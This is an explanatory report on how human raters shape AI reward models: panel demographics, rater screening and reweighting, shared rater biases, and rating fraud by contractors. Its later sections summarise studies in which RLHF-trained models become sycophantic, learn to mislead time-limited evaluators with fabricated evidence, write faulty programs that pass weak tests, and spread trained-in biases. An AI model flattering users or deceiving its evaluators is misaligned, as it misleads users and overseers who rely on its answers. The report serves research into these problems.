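Whether a developer should worry about raters' country, age or politics depends on how much of the difference between raters follows those lines. The variance in raters' leanings, written τ² in the win-rate formula, is the sum of two parts:

τ² = variance between group averages + variance within groups

In the example about faith, all of the variance is between the two halves of the pool. If people within each group differ widely but the group averages are close, balancing the panel by group will change little.

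Four public datasets record who gave each rating, so researchers can use them to check whether it matters who is on the panel. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge the safety of conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains scores that people gave to chatbots' replies in their own conversations, and includes samples that match the British and American censuses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose the best of four replies.

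| Dataset | Raters | Material | Raters per item | Main limit for comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 104, after the team removed 19 | 350 conversations | 104 | The smallest racial group has 13 people |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 4,554 comments | At least 24, with three or more from each of eight regions | Every rater had to read English well |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 1 | Groups may differ in what they asked as well as in how they judged |
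| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Only 2,215 raters form samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |

**Country.** Davani and colleagues found low agreement both among raters from the same region and between those raters and everyone else. In North America, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.11 with outsiders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratio of within-region agreement to agreement with outsiders ranged from 1.00 in the region around China to 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa. It was higher than random grouping would explain in six of the eight regions, but in only three after correcting for multiple tests. Region has an effect, but two people from the same region still disagree nearly as much as they would by chance.

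The team also reports that majorities in different regions often reach opposite verdicts. In four regions, for example, the majority called a comment about transgender athletes offensive, and in the other four it did not. This is weaker evidence of regional differences than it looks, because a regional majority can rest on just three people. If people in every region were evenly divided on a set of comments, the eight majorities would split 4–4 on 27% of them by chance.

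For comments that mentioned social groups, the standard deviation of the eight regional verdicts averaged 0.47. Eight coin tosses would give about 0.46, or 0.50 using the sample formula, so this measure can't distinguish disagreement between regions from disagreement within them.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, using samples that matched the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose one of four replies to each. Most sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, and country explained little of the variation.

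Some of the spread within countries must also be due to chance, because each person made only about seven choices on each dimension. If people chose at random among the three hand-picked replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the survey's scale from 0 to 1.

The apparent conflict with Davani and colleagues, who describe regional differences as substantial, may arise because the two studies asked about different things. Half of the D3CODE comments came from material that had divided earlier raters, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, while the survey used everyday requests. In both studies, most of the disagreement was between people from the same place.

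In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimated an offset (how high a rater scores answers in general) and a slope (how much their score rises when a reward model's score rises by one point) for each of 1,394 PRISM raters. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted either number. Only the link between gender and offset survived correction for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

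If two groups of equal size account for 1.8% of the variance, their averages lie about 0.27 standard deviations apart. Two people from the same group would typically differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, four times as much. But this result concerns how people use a scale, not which answers they like. Two groups could have the same average offset and still prefer opposite answers.

Offensiveness ratings show clearer group differences. In *POPQUORN*, a dataset with ratings from 262 people, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters, according to *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). Women's ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline. Each person gave about 50 ratings, and the published regression controls for the comment but lists no control for the individual rater. If it had none, it overstated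 the certainty of these differences, just as an analysis would if it counted 600 votes from three raters as votes from 600 people.

Whether the panel's makeup appears to matter can also depend on how the analyst models the texts being rated. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of raters' gender after accounting for differences between tweets and languages. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) attributes up to 70% of the variance in ten datasets of subjective labels to differences between the texts.

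Evidence on whether raters' politics matter is especially scarce, because few projects ask about them. *Who and What?* (2026) lists the traits that four datasets recorded. All four recorded gender and age, but only two recorded political views.

If a rater's demographic group strongly affected their ratings, knowing the group would help to predict those ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that adding demographic traits to models of how individuals label toxic content did not significantly improve the predictions. However, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that demographics and questionnaire answers together reduced prediction error by 22%, which implies a starting error of about 0.88. Demographics alone reduced the error to 0.79, and adding the questionnaire answers reduced it to 0.69.

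The different starting points may explain much of the conflict. Orlikowski and colleagues added group information to models that already represented each rater separately, so the group information could help only if it revealed something the rater's own ratings did not. Demographics may be of some use to a developer who knows nothing else about a new rater, but the rater's own ratings are a better guide once they have judged enough items.

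Values may also divide people more sharply than demographics do. Davani and colleagues sorted their raters into six clusters by their answers to a morality questionnaire. Members of one cluster agreed with one another 1.46 times as much as with outsiders, a higher ratio than in any region. But in another cluster the ratio was 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another, even though they had answered the questionnaire similarly.

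### Differences that the answers conceal

Even a well-chosen panel can't express a difference of opinion if all the answers are alike. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer their survey's requests. When they sampled four answers from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values and 30% included one with survival values, so a rater who wanted either kind usually couldn't choose it.

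Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The team used this method to build Community Alignment. An AI judge classified the answers. On replies that the researchers had labelled themselves, its labels matched theirs 80% to 91% of the time.

Small differences between groups' scores don't necessarily mean that the groups have similar values. Raters with different values may give similar scores if the replies they rate vary little. This may have happened in PRISM, even though it took the opening replies in its conversations from 21 models. In experiments with those replies, training failed to steer a language model towards particular values.

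### Experts and lay raters

Choosing raters by expertise makes sense on factual questions because a few experts can be more accurate than a larger panel of non-experts. If raters make independent mistakes, the majority answer of three pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time will be right 97% of the time, compared with only 63% for eleven volunteers who are each right 55% of the time.

DICES is one of the few datasets that show how often experts and lay raters disagree on the same AI outputs. Aroyo and colleagues knew of no other dataset that combined so many varied lay ratings with expert ratings on every item. The DICES experts were company staff who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five then checked the label.

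The expert label and the lay majority differed on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30% (about 105), the expert label was "unsafe" and the lay majority said "safe". The reverse happened on only 4% (about 14). Random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions more evenly, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard.

The way the team counted votes may explain part of the gap. A lay rater counted as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and policy, but the lay verdict was "unsafe" only if most raters called it unsafe. If 40 of the 104 raters noticed a problem, the verdict was still "safe". A majority vote is a poor way to catch a subtle medical error that few people would notice, and a developer might do better to have an expert review anything that a third of raters flag.

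The experts' labels aren't necessarily right either. The experts specialize in the company's own safety rules, so their labels are a good reference for whether an answer follows those rules. The experts are less obviously qualified to judge a drug interaction, and their labels don't measure what the public finds harmful. Each conversation also has only one expert label, so the comparison can't show how often a second expert team would have disagreed with the first.

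### Keeping the raters who agree

Developers often test raters on items the developers have labelled themselves and keep the raters who match. Suppose 70% of the raters in a pool each match the developer's labels on 85% of items. The other 30% have a different sense of what counts as rude and match on 65%. The developer gives everyone a 20-item test and keeps those who match on at least 16.

| | Before the test | After the test |
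|---|---|---|
| Share of raters from the second group | 30% | 6% |
| Average match with the developer's labels | 79% | 84% |
| Agreement between two random raters | 67% | 73% |

About 83% of the first group pass, compared with 12% of the second. (The last row assumes that raters disagree with the developer's labels independently of one another.) Both measures of agreement rise without anyone becoming a better judge, because the panel has lost most of the people who saw things differently.

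That may be what the developer wants if raters stand in for its designers, and agreement between raters is a sensible check on questions of fact. But Coyne considers agreement statistics inappropriate when raters are meant to show how a population's opinions vary, because there is no reason to expect the raters to agree.

The example about faith shows that a more diverse panel can agree less and still be more valid. Two people from the same half of that pool give the same answer 68% of the time, and two from opposite halves do so 32% of the time, so agreement in a large, balanced panel would average about 50%. A panel drawn entirely from the half that welcomes religion would look more reliable, with 68% agreement, but it would report 80% support for the answer with a prayer when support in the whole pool is 50%.

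Lower agreement is harmless here because the aim is to measure opinion, the differences between people are stable, and the developer keeps the split instead of reducing it to one winner. On a factual question, such as whether ibuprofen affects blood-pressure tablets, lower agreement would mean that more raters were wrong. Repeating some items before dropping any raters helps to distinguish careless raters from those who consistently disagree.

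Developers can also remove careless raters without testing their opinions. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed one of five checks, which used comments the team considered undeniably inoffensive. Checks like these are less likely to exclude people for their values than checks built from borderline cases.

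A rule for excluding answers can look neutral but affect some groups more than others. Raters in D3CODE could say that they did not understand a comment, and the team left those answers out of its main analysis. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania used this option about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China. Women used it 5% of the time and men 3%.

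### Balancing a panel

The most direct way to represent a population is to draw raters from it at random. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests borrowing the methods governments use to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects elect representatives. Random selection is fair on average, but any single small panel can still be unrepresentative by chance, as the two panels on faith show. Random selection also costs more than hiring whoever is available on a rating platform.

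They also point to stratified sampling, in which the developer fixes how many raters come from each group. With an even split on faith, a panel of ten would always have five people from each side. If the group sizes match the population, this removes the variance between groups from the panel's error and leaves only the variance within them:

variance from raters' leanings = variance within groups / K

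Balancing a panel on a trait helps more when the trait explains more of the variance in raters' leanings. If it explains 2%, balancing improves the result about as much as hiring 2% more raters, and if it explains half, as much as doubling the panel. A developer who wants to know how assistants should respond to grief would therefore gain more from asking raters about their religion and balancing the panel on that than from balancing it on age.

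Recruiting raters by demographic group can be difficult. Davani and colleagues fell short of their target of 100 people in both South Korea and Qatar. They set quotas only for men and women, because in many countries raters cannot safely disclose a non-binary gender. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers across three age groups, but after removing unreliable raters they had 49 people in the youngest group and 27 in the oldest. Quotas also depend on raters telling the truth about who they are.

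**Reweighting.** If the panel is already unbalanced, the developer can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population but only five of 100 raters. Giving each of those five a weight of 4, and everyone else a weight of 0.84, restores the right proportions. The price is precision, which analysts measure by the effective sample size:

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

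Here the result is 68, so the developer loses about a third of the panel's value. Each of the five minority raters has nearly five times the influence of a majority rater, so one careless person among them can noticeably change the panel's verdict. A panel of three has no minority members about half the time, and then there is nobody to reweight.

Coyne notes that a developer has no reason to reweight ratings if the raters only stand in for its designers, but may have to if it wants to measure public opinion or give the public a say.

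Publishing results separately for each group shows disagreements that an average hides, but a developer needs many more raters to do this well. If about half of the 13 multiracial raters in DICES call a conversation unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 23% to 77%. Splitting raters by both age and ethnicity makes the groups even smaller.

The choice of statistic can also change which group appears to agree most. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. That share is not corrected for chance, which inflates it for groups that call most conversations safe.

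### Adjusting for each rater

Because groups explain so little of how people use a rating scale, a developer may do better to adjust for each person. Raj's method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and then fits a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

With only a few ratings per person, these lines would mostly fit noise. The method therefore moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

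weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

For example, suppose a rater's scores seem to run 20 points higher than average. If the variance between raters is 100 and the noise in a single rating has a variance of 500, then five ratings give an error variance of 100 and a weight of 0.5, so the method would adjust the rater's scores by 10 points. After 20 ratings, the weight would be 0.8 and the adjustment 16 points.

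On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores by 8.58% (95% range 7.6% to 9.4%), from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. When Raj fitted the lines on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the improvement was 7.55%. On *PluriHarms*, the dataset of harm ratings, it was 9.66%.

Most of the gain comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Adjusting only for this offset reduced the error by 7.46%. But the share of comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. When one person compares two answers, their offset applies to both and cancels out, and a positive slope can't reverse the order of the answers. The adjustment is useful when a developer needs the scores themselves, for example to combine ratings from strict and generous raters.

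Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and retrain two language models, which raised accuracy on new users' preferences by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the correction, because the uncorrected reward model would usually pick the same winners in those comparisons.

The method needs at least five ratings from each person, and with about three it did worse than treating everyone alike. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of PRISM's raters. It moves its estimates furthest towards the average for people with few ratings, so if a minority group has contributed less data, it will remove more of what distinguishes that group's members. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when their views matter to the decision.

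## What happens to errors that all the raters share?

Balancing a panel and adjusting for each rater's habits both work by comparing raters with one another, so neither can correct a mistake that nearly all raters make. If most people mistake longer answers for better ones, the reward model will learn to treat length as part of quality.

### A reward model with two features

Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in whether they are correct and whether one is 100 words longer. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show how many points a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to give for each feature, which equals the log odds that raters choose the answer with that feature.

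| How raters behave | Choose the correct answer | Choose the longer of two equally correct answers | Points for correctness | Points for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with no leaning on length | 90% | 50% | 2.2 | 0 |
| One vote in five is a coin toss | 82% | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Half lean towards long answers, half towards short | 90% | 50% | 2.2 | 0 |
| All lean towards long answers | 90% | 60% | 2.2 | 0.4 |

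Random votes pull every percentage towards 50%, so the reward model gives fewer points for correctness but still none for length. Opposite preferences about length also cancel out, as long as both kinds of rater judge enough items. But if all the raters share a preference for longer answers and choose them 60% of the time, adding more raters like them doesn't change that percentage. Collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.4 points that the reward model gives for length.

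Training then acts on these points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training changes how often the language model gives each of the answers it could already give:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours answers with more points. With the points from the last row of the table, each unit of β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9 and the odds of a long one by 1.5. Suppose half the model's answers were long before training, and length was unrelated to correctness.

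| β | Long answers | Correct answers, where 20% were correct at first | Correct answers, where none were correct at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | over 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99% | 0% |

After training, the raters' mild 60–40 leaning had become a 98–2 leaning in the model. Training also made the model more accurate on questions it could sometimes answer correctly. On questions beyond its ability, it could earn a higher reward only by writing more.

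The reward model can also make worse errors than the raters did. If it adds 0.4 points for every extra 100 words, 600 words of padding add 2.4 points, and a padded wrong answer can outscore a short correct one. Raters might reject the padded answer, but they may never have seen a pair like this. Training produces far more answers than any panel has judged, so some are likely to be ones that the reward model's rule scores wrongly.

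### Comparing reward models with people

Testing whether real reward models behave like this requires pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. Four open reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

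The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher about half the time (47.5%), while the human majority preferred it in only 20.9% of pairs. The models also scored vague answers higher about 61% of the time, often when the human majority preferred the specific one. For lists and sycophancy, the models' overall rates were close to people's.

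The team then looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned to treat these features as signs of quality, even if raters chose the answers for other reasons.

The reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher, however, doesn't look like a simple copy of the raters' taste. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in the experiment, where the majority usually chose the shorter answer.

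Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs. That figure is less informative than the overall rates, because many of the majorities were narrow. The published agreement rates imply that only about 16% of the majorities on length and 22% of those on sycophancy were unanimous. Random votes between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if raters sometimes chose "tie", as they could here. Even a perfect model of the pool's opinion would often disagree with majorities like these. For vagueness, 57% were unanimous, but the three raters were the researchers themselves.

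### An audit of five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four near the top of a public ranking and one older. For each question in a set of school mathematics questions, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding should not change which answer a model scores higher.

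The older model rewarded the padding, but several of the newer ones penalised it, so they scored a wrong answer above a correct one more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

The audit also found that the models penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. A reward model with this bias would do badly on the ibuprofen question, where the correct answer was guarded.

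To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then chose the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model had the highest rate, but it also failed 40% of the time when the user suggested the *right* answer, so any extra sentence seems to have made it less accurate. The evidence of sycophancy is clearer for a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, which chose the right answer almost every time the user suggested it, but chose the wrong answer 58% of the time when the user suggested that instead.

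Some of these errors have a simple remedy. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the biases related to length and doubt and, in some models, a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark changed by at most one percentage point.

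The same method failed for sycophancy, because a model that agreed less with mistaken users also agreed less with users who were right. The audit tested finished reward models, so it can't show how much of each bias came from raters rather than the rest of the training.

### Why training can increase agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices would make a language model more sycophantic. For a question in which the user states a false belief, they pair each answer that agrees with the user with each answer that corrects the user, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the average is above zero and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average, and a small amount of training with it will make them more common.

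This average can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.2 in each of the first nine pairs and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is −0.11 and light training makes agreeing answers less common. Strong training is less predictable because it favours the few highest-scoring answers, which may be sycophantic even when the average agreeing answer scores badly.

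The starting model matters too. If it always corrects a certain false belief, it produces no agreeing answers for training to multiply.

The team used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

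So the same reward model can reduce sycophancy on most questions and worsen it on a large minority. The net effect depends on the mix of questions and on how strongly the reward favours each side. In the team's comparison, a fully trained model agreed with mistaken users more often than it had before preference training.

These experiments measured reward models' scores, so the link to raters depends on the theory and on earlier studies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that raters tended to choose answers matching the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The raters may have liked a supportive tone, or they may have shared the user's false belief.

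If the second explanation is common, asking people to rate answers to their own questions should make the problem worse, because the rater then always shares the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. The conjecture would apply to the choices ChatGPT collects from ordinary users, and to PRISM, where people scored replies in their own conversations. Having someone else rate the answers would remove the rater's stake in the question, but not misconceptions that most people hold.

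### Raters misled by the model they rate

Raters see answers from a model that may itself have been trained on ratings, and that training can make its mistakes harder or easier to spot.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and was rewarded by models of human judgement. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each task, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Recruited evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after this training.

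Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers. For the stories, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward came from a model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose reward model. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors than before, depending on the task, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

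The evaluators' comments suggest why. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

Later work weakened the claim that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. The language model was given only the opening, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The models could therefore do little to favour correct answers, and the main thing left to reward was persuasive argument.

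Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general-purpose reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no longer any sign of the reward rising while accuracy fell. When they kept the stories cut short and only switched to the newer model and made minor fixes, that sign also disappeared, but accuracy stayed close to chance.

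They reran only one of the three setups and had no people judge the results. They also accept that the danger is real in principle and say it has occurred in deployed products trained on users' own feedback. Wen and colleagues' results remain good evidence that a model can learn to mislead most evaluators when its reward does not take correctness into account, but poor evidence of how often that happens when a developer gives the reward model the information it needs.

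Raters can also spread a bias without making any mistake. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained language models so that their better answers also tended to contain something unwanted, such as praise for a brand or a political slogan. People who rightly preferred the better answers therefore often chose biased ones. A comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why, so reward models trained on these choices rewarded the bias as well.

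The bias grew even when Hahm and colleagues selected answers with outside reward models that, other things being equal, scored the biased version lower. Those models rewarded quality, and selecting for quality also selected for bias. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the bias did not grow. Techniques meant to make reward models more robust limited the bias only by giving up much of the improvement in quality. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a language model would develop such a pattern without someone training it to.

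### Would more raters or AI judges solve this?

Wen and colleagues' figures for the story task show that adding raters from the same pool can help or harm. The table shows how often a panel would accept a wrong answer, based on the rates for a single evaluator, if all wrong answers were equally convincing and raters voted independently.

| Wrong answers accepted by | One evaluator | A majority of three | A majority of eleven |
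|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 37% | 27% |
| After training | 65% | 72% | 85% |

Extra evaluators would have caught more mistakes before training but approved more of them after training. The true changes would be smaller because real answers vary in how convincing they are, but a bigger panel still does worse on any answer that most of the pool would wrongly approve.

Changing the raters' working conditions can reduce shared errors more than adding people does. In the story task, panels of only three to five people with no time limit produced the reference answers. Much of the evaluators' shared error may therefore have come from having three minutes to check a long text. Recruiting people with different knowledge can also help, as when pharmacists replace volunteers on the ibuprofen question. Neither change would remove a mistake that pharmacists share, or stop a bias from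 correlating with good answers.

AI judges avoid some human weaknesses, such as fatigue, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using non-human feedback. But AI judges can have the same biases as people in a stronger form. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and these models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may do better or worse. Replacing human raters with the tested models to reduce sycophancy would probably have increased it.

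An AI judge may also share errors with the reward model it is supposed to check. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both times.

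Either the two models shared a mistaken view of what is helpful and harmless, or many of those human labels were wrong. Revel and colleagues found signs of wrong labels, since the reward model tended to fail on ambiguous or noisy pairs. Either way, a developer that counted the AI judge and the reward model as two independent votes would be overconfident. Several AI judges trained on similar data could have the same problem.

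Developers can remove some shared errors by training reward models against them. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on extra pairs in which the wordy, vague or jargon-filled answer lost. One model trained against all three habits chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. It chose the jargon-filled answer about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate. Similar training against sycophancy didn't bring the models closer to the choices of human majorities. Fein and colleagues' audit also found that a bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to correct than a bias towards length, which was easy to correct. Developers also have to know about a bias before they can write the extra pairs.

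Checking answers with a program removes people's preferences from the reward, but only for what the program checks. Wen and colleagues rewarded a coding model for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that evaluators accepted. When they rewarded full correctness instead, their models became more accurate, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

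## Who has tilted or spoiled AI ratings, and what is documented?

Honest raters can unknowingly share a mistake. Ratings also go wrong because someone didn't try or wanted a particular result. Four parties have the opportunity to spoil ratings in these ways.

| Party | Possible motives | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | More pay per hour, or objection to the work | Clicking at random, copying a chatbot, lending out an account, choosing the worse answer on purpose |
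| Labour supplier | Filling a large order cheaply, or helping an owner | Choosing and training the raters, deciding which work to pass on |
| Developer that commissions the ratings | A model with the character or politics it wants | Written instructions, sample ratings, dismissal |
| Owner of the system under judgement | A good score, or money that depends on one | Picking the judges, or being one of them |

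One company can fill several of these roles. When a developer pays people to compare its own model with a rival's, it writes the instructions and owns one of the systems.

Most public evidence comes from journalists who obtained internal documents or spoke to anonymous workers. They have found plenty of carelessness and one admitted case of sabotage. They have also described arrangements that would make capture easy, but no AI company has been proven to have used one to alter a rival's ratings.

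### Raters who let a chatbot choose

Contractors on OpenAI's projects may not use AI to do their rating. Cox spoke to three of them for 404 Media in 2026. Two said people had lost their jobs for breaking this rule, and one said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI showed him what they described as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

Other contractors review the ratings and look for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, too many dashes and very fast work. Their written rules forbid the use of AI detectors on the grounds that they are unreliable. The rules also forbid telling a rater what aroused suspicion, since the rater could then hide AI use better. These signs mostly help reviewers check written feedback. If a rater only clicks A or B, the reviewer can check little except speed.

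Mercor, a supplier that hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's article, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Copying a chatbot is carelessness rather than manipulation, because the rater wants to finish quickly and doesn't care which answer wins. It can still do more harm than guessing, because raters who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes. If 30% of a pool copies one chatbot, at least two of the three votes will be copied from it on 22% of items.

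Cox had both documents and workers' accounts, so the evidence for the ban and the dismissals is fairly strong. The only evidence of how common the practice is comes from one contractor, whose impression was that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

Working conditions give raters a reason to work less carefully. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those with a time allowance for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

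A union has an interest in publicising poor conditions, and these are workers' own opinions. But a contractor on a leading AI company's project gave the news site Bianet a concrete example. She said the client drastically cut the time for each task and contractors got no pay for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who checks whether ibuprofen interferes with blood-pressure tablets may not be paid for the task.

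The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst output doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. Still, the contractor said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". The motive was apparently dislike of the work, not money or loyalty to a competitor.

The contractor admits to manipulating ratings, but this is a single anonymous account with no named employer or count of affected items, and Cox does not describe any check of the ratings themselves. The contractor's doubt may be justified on a project with many votes per item, but in datasets with one rater per item, there are no other votes to offset a deliberately bad rating.

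### Spam and borrowed accounts

Scale AI, a company that hires people to produce and label training data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI systems. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme's problems between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore, summarising Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, writes that contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT, and that many still got paid.

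Google's projects often called for people with advanced degrees. A former manager told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some people Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

Scale replied that Inc.'s story contained many inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the work. Both accounts can be partly true, because the documents cover what contributors submitted, not what Google received. The examples are also of written work, not choices between two answers. They are good evidence of careless or dishonest work at a supplier, though Landymore's account is second-hand. They are weaker evidence that bad ratings entered a Google reward model.

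Scale's attempts to stop the spam could have distorted its panels too. In some memos, Scale told staff to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest raters along with spammers and changes whose opinions the panel represents. Supervisors were also told to run entries through ZeroGPT, the kind of AI-text detector that reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use.

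Raters can evade a ban on their country by working from someone else's account. Two reporters investigated the trade in these accounts for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Rating companies pay according to the country where a worker is registered, so an account in Spain or Canada is worth more than one in Kenya. Sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp offer accounts for Outlier, a platform Scale owns, and for other companies such as Prolific. The buyer then connects through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in the right country.

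One seller asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, so two hours of work would have covered the price. Other owners keep their accounts and split the wages with whoever does the work. A worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account let him have half.

The reporters tested the market from several sides:

- One posed as a Spaniard willing to open an account for a stranger. The stranger started the application, and the reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of his identity document.
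- Under the same name, he tried to buy an account. He paid $100, the seller demanded another $50, and the account never arrived.
- Under a Romanian name, the team advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the work, and two of them supplied images of earlier jobs on Canadian and Italian accounts.

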